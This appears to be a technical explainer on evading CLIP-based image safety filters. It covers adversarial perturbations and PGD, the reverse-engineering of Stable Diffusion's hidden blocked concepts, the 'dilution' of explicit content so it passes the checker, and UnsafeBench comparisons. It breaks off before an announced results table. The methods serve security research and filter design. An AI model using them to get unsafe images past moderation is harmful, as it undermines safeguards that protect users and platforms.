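# Evading CLIP-based safety filters, image detectors and evaluation metrics

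## How CLIP embeddings are used to judge images, and why small changes can mislead them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that turns images and texts into vectors, so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar vectors. OpenAI published it in 2021, and developers have since built it into many systems that make decisions about images. Some of these systems block sexual or otherwise explicit images, usually labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"). Others flag AI-generated images, pick training data for new models, or score how well a picture matches a text. All of them are CLIP-based judges, meaning systems that decide about or score an image based on the position of its vector.

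A system that judges images by their CLIP embeddings takes little compute to run and is often accurate on ordinary images. But someone who wants a wrong answer can alter an image too slightly for anyone to notice and still move its embedding far enough to change the result. This is possible because of what the embeddings contain and how little further processing they usually get.

### What CLIP learns

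Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They gathered the pairs with 500,000 search queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query so that no single subject would dominate. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. In the ViT-B/32 version, described in *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), the image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and outputs an embedding of 512 numbers.

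The measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. In training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. Of these $N^2$ cosines, $N$ belong to real pairs and the other $N^2-N$ to wrong ones. The loss for image $i$ is

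$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(a\,s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a\,s_{ij})}$$

where $a$ is a scale factor that the model learns along with everything else. A matching term asks the reverse question, which image goes with a given caption, and the total loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the task for each image amounts to picking one right caption out of 32,768.

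This loss depends on differences between cosines, so it can be low even if a real pair doesn't score close to 1. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of the two wrong captions in its batch. With $a=1$, the right caption gets a probability of only 37%. With $a=100$, it gets more than 99.999%, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. This is one reason even good image-text matches tend to score only about 0.3. Images and texts also occupy largely separate regions of the space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

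A CLIP embedding summarizes an image in a way that helps distinguish its caption from other captions, so it may leave out details that rarely help make that distinction. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which an unordered bag of words was enough to train a strong model of this type, so the training does little to make the model learn how words combine. The original training also did nothing to keep embeddings stable under small pixel changes. Radford and colleagues varied the images only by taking random square crops.

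### Four ways to judge an image

Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $\psi(t)$ for the embedding of text $t$.

The simplest judge compares the image with a fixed list of texts. Its developer writes down descriptions $t_1,\dots,t_K$ of unwanted content, computes their embeddings once, and sets a threshold $\tau_k$ for each. The judge blocks the image if

$$\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)>\tau_k\quad\text{for at least one }k.$$

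The safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion uses a threshold rule of this form. A similar rule uses no thresholds and assigns the image to the description with the highest cosine similarity. CLIP uses this second rule to sort images into classes for which it had no labelled examples, and Radford and colleagues note that the text vectors then serve as the weights of a linear classifier.

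A developer who has labelled examples can train a head instead, a small classifier on top of the embedding. In its plainest version,

$$h(x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot\phi(x)+b\big),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The encoder itself usually stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, examined two detectors that consist of exactly this, a frozen encoder and one trained layer.

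The labelled examples can also do the work directly, without any training. Given stored images $x_1,\dots,x_M$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_M$, the judge finds the one most similar to the new image and copies its label:

$$\hat y(x)=y_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x_i)\big).$$

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, built an NSFW detector this way from 1,500 stored images. The detector compares images with images, so the modality gap does not affect it.

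The fourth way to judge an image is to report the similarity as a score, without making a decision. The best-known such score is CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues define as $2.5\cdot\max(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)),0)$. The factor of 2.5 stretches the cosines they observed, roughly 0 to 0.4, to the range from 0 to 1.

All four apply very simple operations to the embedding. Once the embedding has length 1, its cosine with a fixed vector is a weighted sum of its entries, and the plain head also computes a weighted sum of them internally. Nearly all the complexity is in $\phi$. If somebody can steer the embedding, no later stage prevents them from steering the result.

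### Perturbations, attackers and measures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a model's output. The usual way to state the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(J(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $J$ is the judge, $y$ is the correct verdict, and $L$ measures how wrong the judge is. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The altered image must also remain a valid image. A common budget is 8/255, which allows each value to move by at most eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale used in ordinary image files.

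Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, nested this maximisation inside a search for model weights that keep the worst-case error small. Solving both problems together is called adversarial training: the model trains on perturbed images so that its output stays stable under them. To find the perturbations, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is still the standard method. PGD computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the error, takes a short step in the direction that raises it, brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. On two collections of very small images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final errors clustered tightly with no outliers. This made it plausible, though not proven, that PGD finds nearly the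 worst perturbation that gradient methods can reach. A better attack may still fool a model that survives PGD, so accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation.

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the encoder, and a black-box attacker knows none of the internals. Attackers without full access can compute a perturbation on a model they do have and try it on the target. If it also works there, it is said to transfer. Transfer is not guaranteed. De Rosa and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly between CLIP-based detectors and detectors built on convolutional networks, an older design for image models.

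Three measures recur in tests of these systems. The attack success rate is the share of correctly judged images whose verdict the attack overturns. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the judge still gets right under attack, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, spell out how the two relate:

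$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

If a filter classifies 95% of untouched images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 60% of those, its robust accuracy is 38%. For a safety filter, the type of error also needs to be reported, because letting an unsafe image through is a different failure from blocking a harmless one.

The third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random positive a higher score than a random negative, so it does not depend on a threshold. Suppose a detector scores three AI-generated images at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two photographs at 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. If an attacker lowers the scores of all three generated images to 0.05, the AUROC falls to 0%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to score photographs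 higher than generated images, and changing the threshold does not fix this.

### A linear toy example

A simple linear score explains much of why a brightness change of eight steps out of 255 can matter. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w\cdot x+b$. A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every weight has size 0.0005, some positive and some negative, and that each value can change by at most 8/255, about 0.0314.

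The attacker raises each pixel value that has a positive weight by the full budget and lowers each one that has a negative weight. Every change then adds the same tiny amount to the score, 0.0314 × 0.0005, or about 0.000016. There are 150,528 of them, all pushing the same way:

$$150{,}528\times 0.0005\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 2.4 .$$

Now let a coin toss decide for each pixel value whether it goes up or down by 8/255. The individual contributions are as large as before, but their signs are random and they mostly cancel. A sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt n$, and the square root of 150,528 is 388, so

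$$388\times 0.0005\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.006 .$$

Both perturbed images differ from the original by exactly 8/255 in every value, but the aligned change shifts the score 388 times as far as the change with signs chosen by coin toss. If ordinary images score between −1 and 1 and the filter blocks everything above 0, the aligned change can flip any decision, while the random change typically flips only decisions on images that scored very close to 0.

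Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the aligned shift is $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This growth assumes that the weights don't shrink as inputs are added, but the factor of $\sqrt n$ between aligned and random changes doesn't depend on that assumption. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers in general withstand random noise better than adversarial change by a factor proportional to $\sqrt n$, when both are measured by the overall length of the change.

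Random noise is therefore a poor way to test or defend a model that judges images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of the digits they altered to attack it. When they added random noise during training, the error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on adversarial examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

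### Where the linear picture stops

A CLIP encoder is a deep network, and its output is not a weighted sum of pixels. Close to a given image it behaves almost like one. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) writes this out for the CLIP image encoder: under a small change $n$,

$$\phi(x+n)\approx\phi(x)+J(x)\,n ,$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ holds the rate at which each entry of the embedding responds to each pixel. Each row of $J(x)$ plays the part of $w$ in the toy example. The same work uses the formula to argue that attacked images are "falsely stable", in that a little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of natural images. So an embedding that holds steady under noise is no sign that the image is clean.

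*Semantic Router* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that accept images, tested how far the linear approximation holds by comparing its predictions with true image features at growing distances. After a step of length 2, the prediction was still good, with an error of 0.16 and a similarity of 0.97 to the true features. At larger steps the similarity fell to 0.64, so the prediction still gave a rough direction but not accurate values. A change of 8/255 in all 150,528 pixel values has a length of about 12 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and more on the other common scales. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 therefore probably goes beyond the range where the linear formula is numerically accurate.

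Older work on smaller networks challenged the linear explanation itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made up of many linear pieces and traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. If the explanation held strictly, the line would stay within one piece, but it crossed many, and more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient also changed along the way, by more than 250% on average compared with its value at the starting image. CLIP's transformer encoders do not consist of linear pieces, so these counts do not apply to them, but the linear explanation may be inexact for them too. Mądry and colleagues had seen a milder form of this effect, in which larger perturbations bore less resemblance to the gradient at the original image. This is why PGD recomputes the gradient after every step. De Rosa and colleagues note that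 a single step is optimal only as the budget approaches zero.

The figures 2.4 and 0.006 illustrate a mechanism and don't predict how CLIP behaves, but that doesn't mean deep encoders are safer than the toy model. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the comparison of random and worst-case noise to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on how sharply the boundary between the classes curves. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one gradient step is enough to flip the output of fully connected networks with random weights, so a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything wrong.

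The most direct test of the role of dimension is a recent study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained separate classifiers for each size, including one type with a trained head on a frozen CLIP encoder. They then looked for the smallest mean squared change that let an attack succeed on 90% of the images. For the undefended CLIP classifier on pictures of food, this threshold fell from about 4.0 millionths at the smallest size to 0.6 millionths at the largest. The second figure corresponds to a typical change of one fifth of a brightness step. Forcing a particular wrong label required only a modestly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and the difference narrowed as images grew.

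In the CLIP tests, the software resized every picture to 224 by 224 before encoding it, so higher resolution gave the attacker more pixel values to adjust without enlarging the encoder's input. The study also weakens the explanation that high dimension alone causes vulnerability. Theorems supporting that explanation assume that each class of images is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible pixel values, but the classes measured in the study occupied a tiny share of that space, and the share shrank as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry and how much from the design of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) seeks the cause in the dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept, and examines CLIP to see whether the problem extends beyond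 models trained on fixed labels. For anyone running a filter, the cause matters less than the point on which all sides agree, that such perturbations exist and gradient methods find them.

### One public encoder, many judges

Radford and colleagues released CLIP's weights, so anyone can compute the embedding of any image and the gradient that shows how to move it. A company that builds a filter on CLIP keeps secret only what it adds, such as a list of texts with thresholds, a head of a few thousand weights or a folder of labelled images. Croce and colleagues regard this grey-box setting as the realistic one, because public encoders are often used and the labelled images behind them usually aren't public.

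Keeping the verdict function secret protects less than one might expect. An attacker who does not know it can still alter an unwanted image so that its embedding moves close to those of harmless images. A reasonably accurate head will then pass the image whatever its exact weights, and the nearest labelled image will most likely be harmless too. However, an attacker who does not know the cut-off cannot check whether the embedding has moved far enough, so some attempts will fail where a white-box attacker would have succeeded.

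The same altered image can fool two services that use different heads on the same encoder, so putting one filter behind the other adds less protection than their separate error rates on ordinary images would suggest. Separately trained encoders can also be linked through their training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, a public dataset on which the open-source OpenCLIP models were then trained. This is a reason to suspect that these encoders share weaknesses, though only a transfer test can establish that they do.

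An operator who discovers an attack can retrain the head or move the threshold within hours, but neither step changes how the encoder responds to pixels, so an attacker who targets the embedding can continue as before. A lasting fix has to replace the encoder or add a second check that does not rely on it. Unless a new encoder reproduces the old embeddings on unmodified images, the operator must also redo every threshold, head and stored vector that depended on them.

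## The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022 for anyone to download and run. It came with a safety checker that examines each finished image and replaces it with a black one if it looks sexually explicit. The checker is the simplest kind of CLIP-based filter, a list of text embeddings with a threshold for each. Its developers published the code and the embeddings but kept the original texts secret. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the checker works, then recovered the texts.

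### How the checker decides

The checker works on the finished picture, not the user's prompt. It normalises the pixel values and passes them to the image encoder of ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP whose embeddings have 768 numbers. It then compares the resulting embedding with 20 stored text embeddings. Seventeen stand for content to block. The other three, which Rando and colleagues call "special care" concepts, stand for depictions of children. A match with one of these three doesn't block a picture by itself, but it makes the checker stricter about the other 17.

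Write $u$ for the picture's embedding, $s_1,s_2,s_3$ for the special care vectors with thresholds $\theta_j$, and $c_1,\dots,c_{17}$ for the blocked concepts with thresholds $\tau_k$. In the code that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, distributes with its open-source library diffusers, the checker first sets an adjustment $d$:

$$d=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if } \cos(u,s_j)>\theta_j \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

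It then blocks the picture if

$$\cos(u,c_k)-\tau_k+d>0\quad\text{for at least one }k.$$

Adding 0.01 to every score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix swaps the two values of $d$, but their main text matches the code.)

Suppose the generator draws a family on a beach and the checker computes the scores below, which are invented for this example. The scores for the 17 vectors not shown are all far below their thresholds.

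| Vector | Cosine | Threshold | Difference | Difference + 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special care vector | 0.206 | 0.200 | +0.006 | – |
| Concept A | 0.171 | 0.190 | −0.019 | −0.009 |
| Concept B | 0.204 | 0.210 | −0.006 | +0.004 |

The special care cosine exceeds its threshold, so the checker adds 0.01 to the concept scores. This raises concept B's score above zero, and the user gets a black image. If the same beach scene showed only adults and the special care cosine were 0.150, concept B's score would stay at −0.006 and the user would see the picture.

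The extra strictness is slight. Lowering a cosine threshold from 0.20 to 0.19 widens the angle by roughly 0.6 degrees, from about 78.5 degrees. The developers noted in the code that a larger adjustment would strengthen the filter but also block more harmless pictures.

The checker also never combines its scores, so a picture that falls 0.001 short of all 17 thresholds passes, while one that exceeds a single threshold by 0.001 is blocked. After blocking a picture, the program displays a message suggesting that the user try again with a different prompt or random seed, the number that determines the generator's starting noise.

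### Recovering the hidden concepts

CLIP has no function that turns an embedding back into words, but anyone can run its text encoder, and it is not hard to guess what an image filter might block. Rando and colleagues therefore treated the vectors like stolen password hashes. A hash is a scrambled version of a password. Nobody can unscramble it directly, but an attacker can scramble every word in a dictionary and look for a match.

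To identify the concepts behind the checker's stored vectors, the researchers first had to find out which version of CLIP it used, since no documentation named it. They found the answer in code changes that the developers had proposed but not merged. They then built a dictionary from the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of offensive terms, a list of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. A cosine of 1 between a word's embedding and a stored vector meant that they had found the concept. Some concepts were phrases, which they could guess from the best-scoring words. Encoding and comparing the whole list took about a minute on one rented graphics card.

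The search recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly. For the other two, the best guesses had cosines of 0.93 and 0.95 with the stored vectors. It also recovered two of the three special care concepts exactly and the third with a cosine of 0.94. After releasing their paper, Rando and colleagues learned that LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-2B dataset, had the concepts in plain text in a public repository that nothing linked to. The list confirmed the exact matches. It also showed that a near match can differ in meaning, since the guess that scored 0.93 was a phrase about people in general, while the hidden concept referred to children.

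All 17 blocked concepts were about nudity or sex, and none covered violence, gore or other disturbing subjects. This explained why Rando and colleagues had already seen violent pictures pass the filter in their own trials. The special care stage only tightens thresholds on sexual concepts, so violent pictures of children passed too. Stable Diffusion also didn't restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time in its own generator, DALL·E.

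Rando and colleagues ran these trials as illustrations and did not measure how often the checker errs on a representative set of pictures. That error rate matters little for violence, because the checker has no concept for violence and can catch a violent picture only by accident. For sexual content, which the checker was built to catch, the trials show only that it can fail.

### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

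The checker also produced false positives. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, none of them explicit, and the checker blocked eight. When they put Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman in the same scene, it blocked none. All the blocked pictures they show exceeded the threshold for the concept "nsfw", and some also came close to other concepts.

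With only fifteen pictures, the true share could lie anywhere between about 27% and 79%. But the contrast with the other people suggests that the swimsuit alone was not the cause. Rando and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP, which places pictures of Trump unusually close to the "nsfw" vector. The developers need not have intended this, since they chose the word and the threshold but the association came from the encoder. Rando and colleagues also report two abstract images, found by a Twitter user, that the checker matched with both a special care concept and concepts about nudity.

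False alarms also affected research. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) did not use the checker to count inappropriate pictures because of its high false positive rate, but still considered it suitable for warning users. This distinction is sensible, since a user who gets a black square by mistake can generate another picture, while false alarms would inflate a researcher's count.

### Why one vector can miss part of a picture

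Rando and colleagues found that explicit pictures were more likely to pass the safety checker when they also contained a lot of unrelated detail, an effect the researchers call dilution. With one such scene, about half of the explicit pictures passed. Dilution works without knowledge of the hidden concepts.

A simplified calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose that the embedding of a picture with $m$ equally prominent parts were the sum of $m$ vectors of length 1, one for each part, all at right angles to each other, and that CLIP then rescaled the sum to length 1. Suppose also that the explicit part alone has a cosine of 0.25 with a blocked concept and the other parts have a cosine of 0. The cosine of the whole picture is then

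$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt m}.$$

The cosine similarity is 0.25 with one part, which is above a threshold of 0.19. It falls to 0.177 with two parts, so the picture passes, and to 0.125 with four.

CLIP does not actually add up parts in this way, and the embeddings of different subjects are not at right angles, so the actual drop is less regular. A drop is still to be expected from training on captions, since a caption for a crowded scene describes more than one thing. But a safety rule depends on whether *any* part of the picture is explicit, so it needs the highest score among the parts, while the whole-picture cosine behaves more like an average.

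Rando and colleagues therefore propose cutting the picture into segments and checking each one separately. They also suggest training CLIP further, so that explicit content weighs more heavily in the embedding, and adding a separate filter on the user's prompt, like the one DALL·E already had. They did not test any of these remedies.

Checking segments separately can increase false positives. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one segment in 9.6% of harmless pictures with ten segments. The developer would have to raise the thresholds to compensate, which would lose some of the benefit. Checking isolated segments can also miss pictures that are explicit only because of how their parts relate to each other. Rando and colleagues expected removing sexual content from the generator's training data to help more than any filter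 on its output.

Dilution changes what is in the picture. Later researchers found that adversarial perturbations, which do not, can also get unsafe pictures past the checker.

### The dispute over hidden rules

The developers gave two different reasons for hiding the concepts. When Rando and colleagues sent them the findings, they agreed that the filter was far from perfect and explained that they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit terms. The other reason, to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, appears in a passage that natolambert wrote for a model's documentation in *Add safety module functionality to readme* and that the maintainers accepted. One reader objected that people needed at least broad hints of what the filter detects besides nudity, so they could be sure it stops certain things or find out whether it hides too much. The audit showed that the filter targets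 only nudity and sex.

Rando and colleagues accepted the point about explicit terms but thought that the harm from secrecy outweighed it. Developers who built products on Stable Diffusion could not tell that they needed a separate filter for violence. Outsiders could not read the rules, so they could not help improve them. An operator could also use the same technique to censor subjects secretly. Rando and colleagues appealed to a long-standing principle of computer security, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They asked developers to document their filters, keep a public record of known failures and name a contact to whom researchers can report flaws. They also criticised the release schedule. Stability AI gave researchers access 12 days before the public, in part to learn about risks, but did not include the filter until three days before the public launch.

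The evidence favours the critics on reverse-engineering. The vectors and thresholds come with the code, so anyone who wants to evade the checker can run it on a picture and read all 17 scores without knowing the concepts. Withholding the words hindered people who wanted to know what the filter was for. Secrecy might achieve more on a company's own server, where outsiders see only the verdicts and the company can limit how many pictures they test. Wanting to spare users a list of explicit terms is easier to defend, but a content warning before the list would have done that too.

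Later documentation added little information. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group that developed Stable Diffusion, has "More information needed" under training data, testing data, metrics and results. Its discussion of limitations comes largely from OpenAI's model card for CLIP, including a warning that CLIP's performance and biases can depend heavily on which categories a developer includes or leaves out. The developers of the safety checker kept its categories secret. Hugging Face's *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines* commit the Diffusers team to explaining its choices to users.

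### The checker in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* still listed the checker as a component of the main Stable Diffusion pipeline, and the default settings required it. An August 2026 copy of the library on the code-hosting site GitVerse contains an example script that loads the checker. The checker therefore probably still ships with diffusers, although an example script can remain after the code it relies on is removed. The library is in active development, and Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.42.1, a security fix, under 27 October 2026.

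The checker examines only finished images, so developers can attach it to any image generator. The makers of newer models have mostly described other safeguards. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says the company removes unsafe images from the training data of the Stable Diffusion versions it develops alone, and filters prompts and outputs on its own hosted services. Rando and colleagues had recommended removing unsafe training images over filtering outputs.

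Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski's early alternative to the checker, steers the generator away from unwanted content while it forms the picture. It uses a written description of that content, which covers violence, self-harm and hate as well as nudity. Users can read and edit this description. The method therefore avoids both the narrow coverage and the secrecy of the original checker. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* page now marks Safe Latent Diffusion as deprecated, which means people can still use it, but the library's maintainers no longer test it or accept changes to it.

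Black Forest Labs, which was founded by the creators of the original Stable Diffusion according to Willison's *25 posts tagged “stable-diffusion”*, has taken a different route with its FLUX models. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes filtering the training data, training the finished model further to suppress certain content, and supplying filters for deployers to run. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card covers filters for both inputs and outputs. The licence requires deployers to use filters or manual review, and the company may contact them at random to verify that they do. For the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] models, according to a model card hosted by FriendliAI, the company requires this of deployers using the versions with 9 billion parameters but only encourages filters for those with 4 billion.

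At least one FLUX filter seems to no longer compare embeddings with a list. In *Correct safety filter*, a correction to the model card of the earlier image editor FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], Apolinário names a component called PixtralContentFilter. Pixtral is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, so the filter presumably uses such a model to assess the picture.

NVIDIA kept a CLIP-type encoder but added a trained classifier on top of it. Its *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, published for the video generator Cosmos and last updated in January 2025, classifies video frames as safe or unsafe from their SigLIP embeddings. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from pairs of images and texts. The guardrail also includes a keyword list, a language model that screens prompts and a filter that blurs faces. Hugging Face's *Cosmos* documentation shows that the Cosmos pipelines in diffusers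 load a separate safety checker. The trained classifier does not depend on a developer's choice of words and thresholds, but it still receives one vector for each frame, so dilution could affect it too.

Users of hosted services may find it hard to learn which safety checker a service uses. The hosting company Replicate says in *Safety checking*, a help page from early 2025, that Stability AI's SDXL and the FLUX models include a safety checker against nudity, violence and other unsafe content, and that the checker can be too restrictive. The page does not identify the checker. If it is the original one, which covers 17 concepts, the statement about violence is wrong.

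Black Forest Labs is more open about the limits of its safeguards than the makers of the 2022 checker were when they released it. The company writes that there are "no silver bullets", that people can run open-weight models without any filter, and that it cannot recall every copy once someone finds a flaw. It had the moderation firm Cinder test its own and competitors' models with about 3,800 prompts. By its account, the additional training cut successful attacks on its own models by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The test did not cover retraining a model to undo these safeguards. The company also reports that standard moderation during deployment can nearly eliminate the remaining failures, but gives no figure.

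## Image safety classifiers compared on UnsafeBench

Rando and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion's safety checker can fail, but they did not measure how often. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024; conference version October 2025) measured this for the checker and seven other image classifiers. It tested all eight on unaltered images, and those with public weights under attack as well. Three of the eight are vision-language models (VLMs), which developers have since used increasingly for moderation. The benchmark's averages make both the CLIP-based classifiers and the VLMs look more robust to attack than the individual results do.

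### The images and the classifiers

The researchers started from the 11 kinds of unsafe content in OpenAI's 2022 policy for DALL·E, which range from sexual, violent and hateful images to political content and spam. They turned the definitions into 158 search terms and used them to search LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. They labelled 6,098 of the results safe and 4,048 unsafe, and discarded those they could not classify. That left 5,060 images from the web and 5,086 generated by AI.

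Three of the paper's authors labelled the images. Their agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the classifiers' measured errors are therefore probably on images that people also disagree about.

Qu and colleagues call five of the classifiers conventional, and four of these use CLIP. SD_Filter is the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which has a fixed list of concepts. Q16 compares an image's embedding with two vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. Its developers started from the embeddings of two ordinary phrases and tuned them on 2,941 labelled images, so the final vectors no longer correspond to any wording. MultiHeaded adds five heads to CLIP, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and was trained on only 800 AI-generated pictures. NSFW_Detector, from LAION, has a single head that mainly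 detects sexual content. The fifth classifier, NudeNet, uses a convolutional network called Xception instead of CLIP. Its developers trained it on about 160,000 automatically labelled images.

The VLMs, all from 2023, are LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The researchers asked each VLM about each image in three different wordings. Because VLMs reply in sentences, the researchers used a small language model called RoBERTa to classify the replies as safe, unsafe or uncertain, then took the majority. If a VLM refused to answer, they counted the image as flagged.

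### Accuracy on unaltered images

The benchmark reports F1 scores. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, recall $R$ is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Over all 11 categories, GPT-4V had an F1 score of 0.709, InstructBLIP 0.559 and LLaVA 0.549. The last two scores are lower than that of a filter that flags every image. About 40% of the images are unsafe, so such a filter has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. No conventional classifier covers all the categories, so none has an overall score.

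Sexual content allows the widest comparison, since every classifier except Q16 covers it:

| Classifier | Type | F1, web images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | CLIP | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| NudeNet | Xception | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| LLaVA | VLM | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | VLM | 0.796 | 0.757 |
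| GPT-4V | VLM | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The safety checker comes second on web images, but its score drops by more than 0.1 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was built to screen. Qu and colleagues attribute such drops largely to training data. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world images and lose accuracy on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and does better on them. This explanation fits the safety checker less well, because its developers never trained it on labelled images, and only its underlying CLIP encoder was trained on examples.

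F1 scores from two sets of images are also hard to compare, because F1 depends on the share of images that are unsafe. A filter that catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.80 if half the images are unsafe, but 0.71 if 30% are. Part of the safety checker's drop could come from a difference in that share.

A small follow-up experiment avoids this problem. Qu and colleagues took realistic unsafe photographs that NSFW_Detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly, and used Stable Diffusion to redraw them as oil paintings at six style strengths. They also rearranged the photographs into grids of smaller pictures. After removing versions whose content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. The three classifiers generally recognised fewer images as unsafe when the painting style was stronger or the grid was finer. So changes in style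 and layout can hide unsafe content from these classifiers without a computed perturbation.

All the classifiers had trouble with hateful images. Q16 had the best F1, 0.533, while GPT-4V scored 0.423. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images (14%) but wrongly flagged more safe ones (43%), so a platform that cares most about stopping hateful images might prefer it despite its lower score. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi symbols.

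Cost helps explain why people kept using the smaller classifiers. GPT-4V took about 50 minutes to classify 1,000 images and cost about $20. At that price, screening LAION-5B would have cost about $117 million. Researchers often combined Q16 with NudeNet instead, and flagged an image if either classifier did. This pair scored 0.665 on the categories it covers.

### Accuracy under attack

Qu and colleagues then attacked the seven classifiers whose weights are public. They could not attack GPT-4V this way, because the attacks need gradients, so the benchmark has no robustness figure for its most accurate classifier.

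For each of the seven classifiers, the researchers drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, and repeated the draw three times. The perturbation budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half brightness steps out of 255. Robust accuracy here covers only these correctly classified images.

They used random noise and three attacks that follow gradients. FGSM is the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. PGD took up to 100 steps. DeepFool also works in steps and looks for the shortest way across the boundary between two verdicts. The results for web images, in percent, were:

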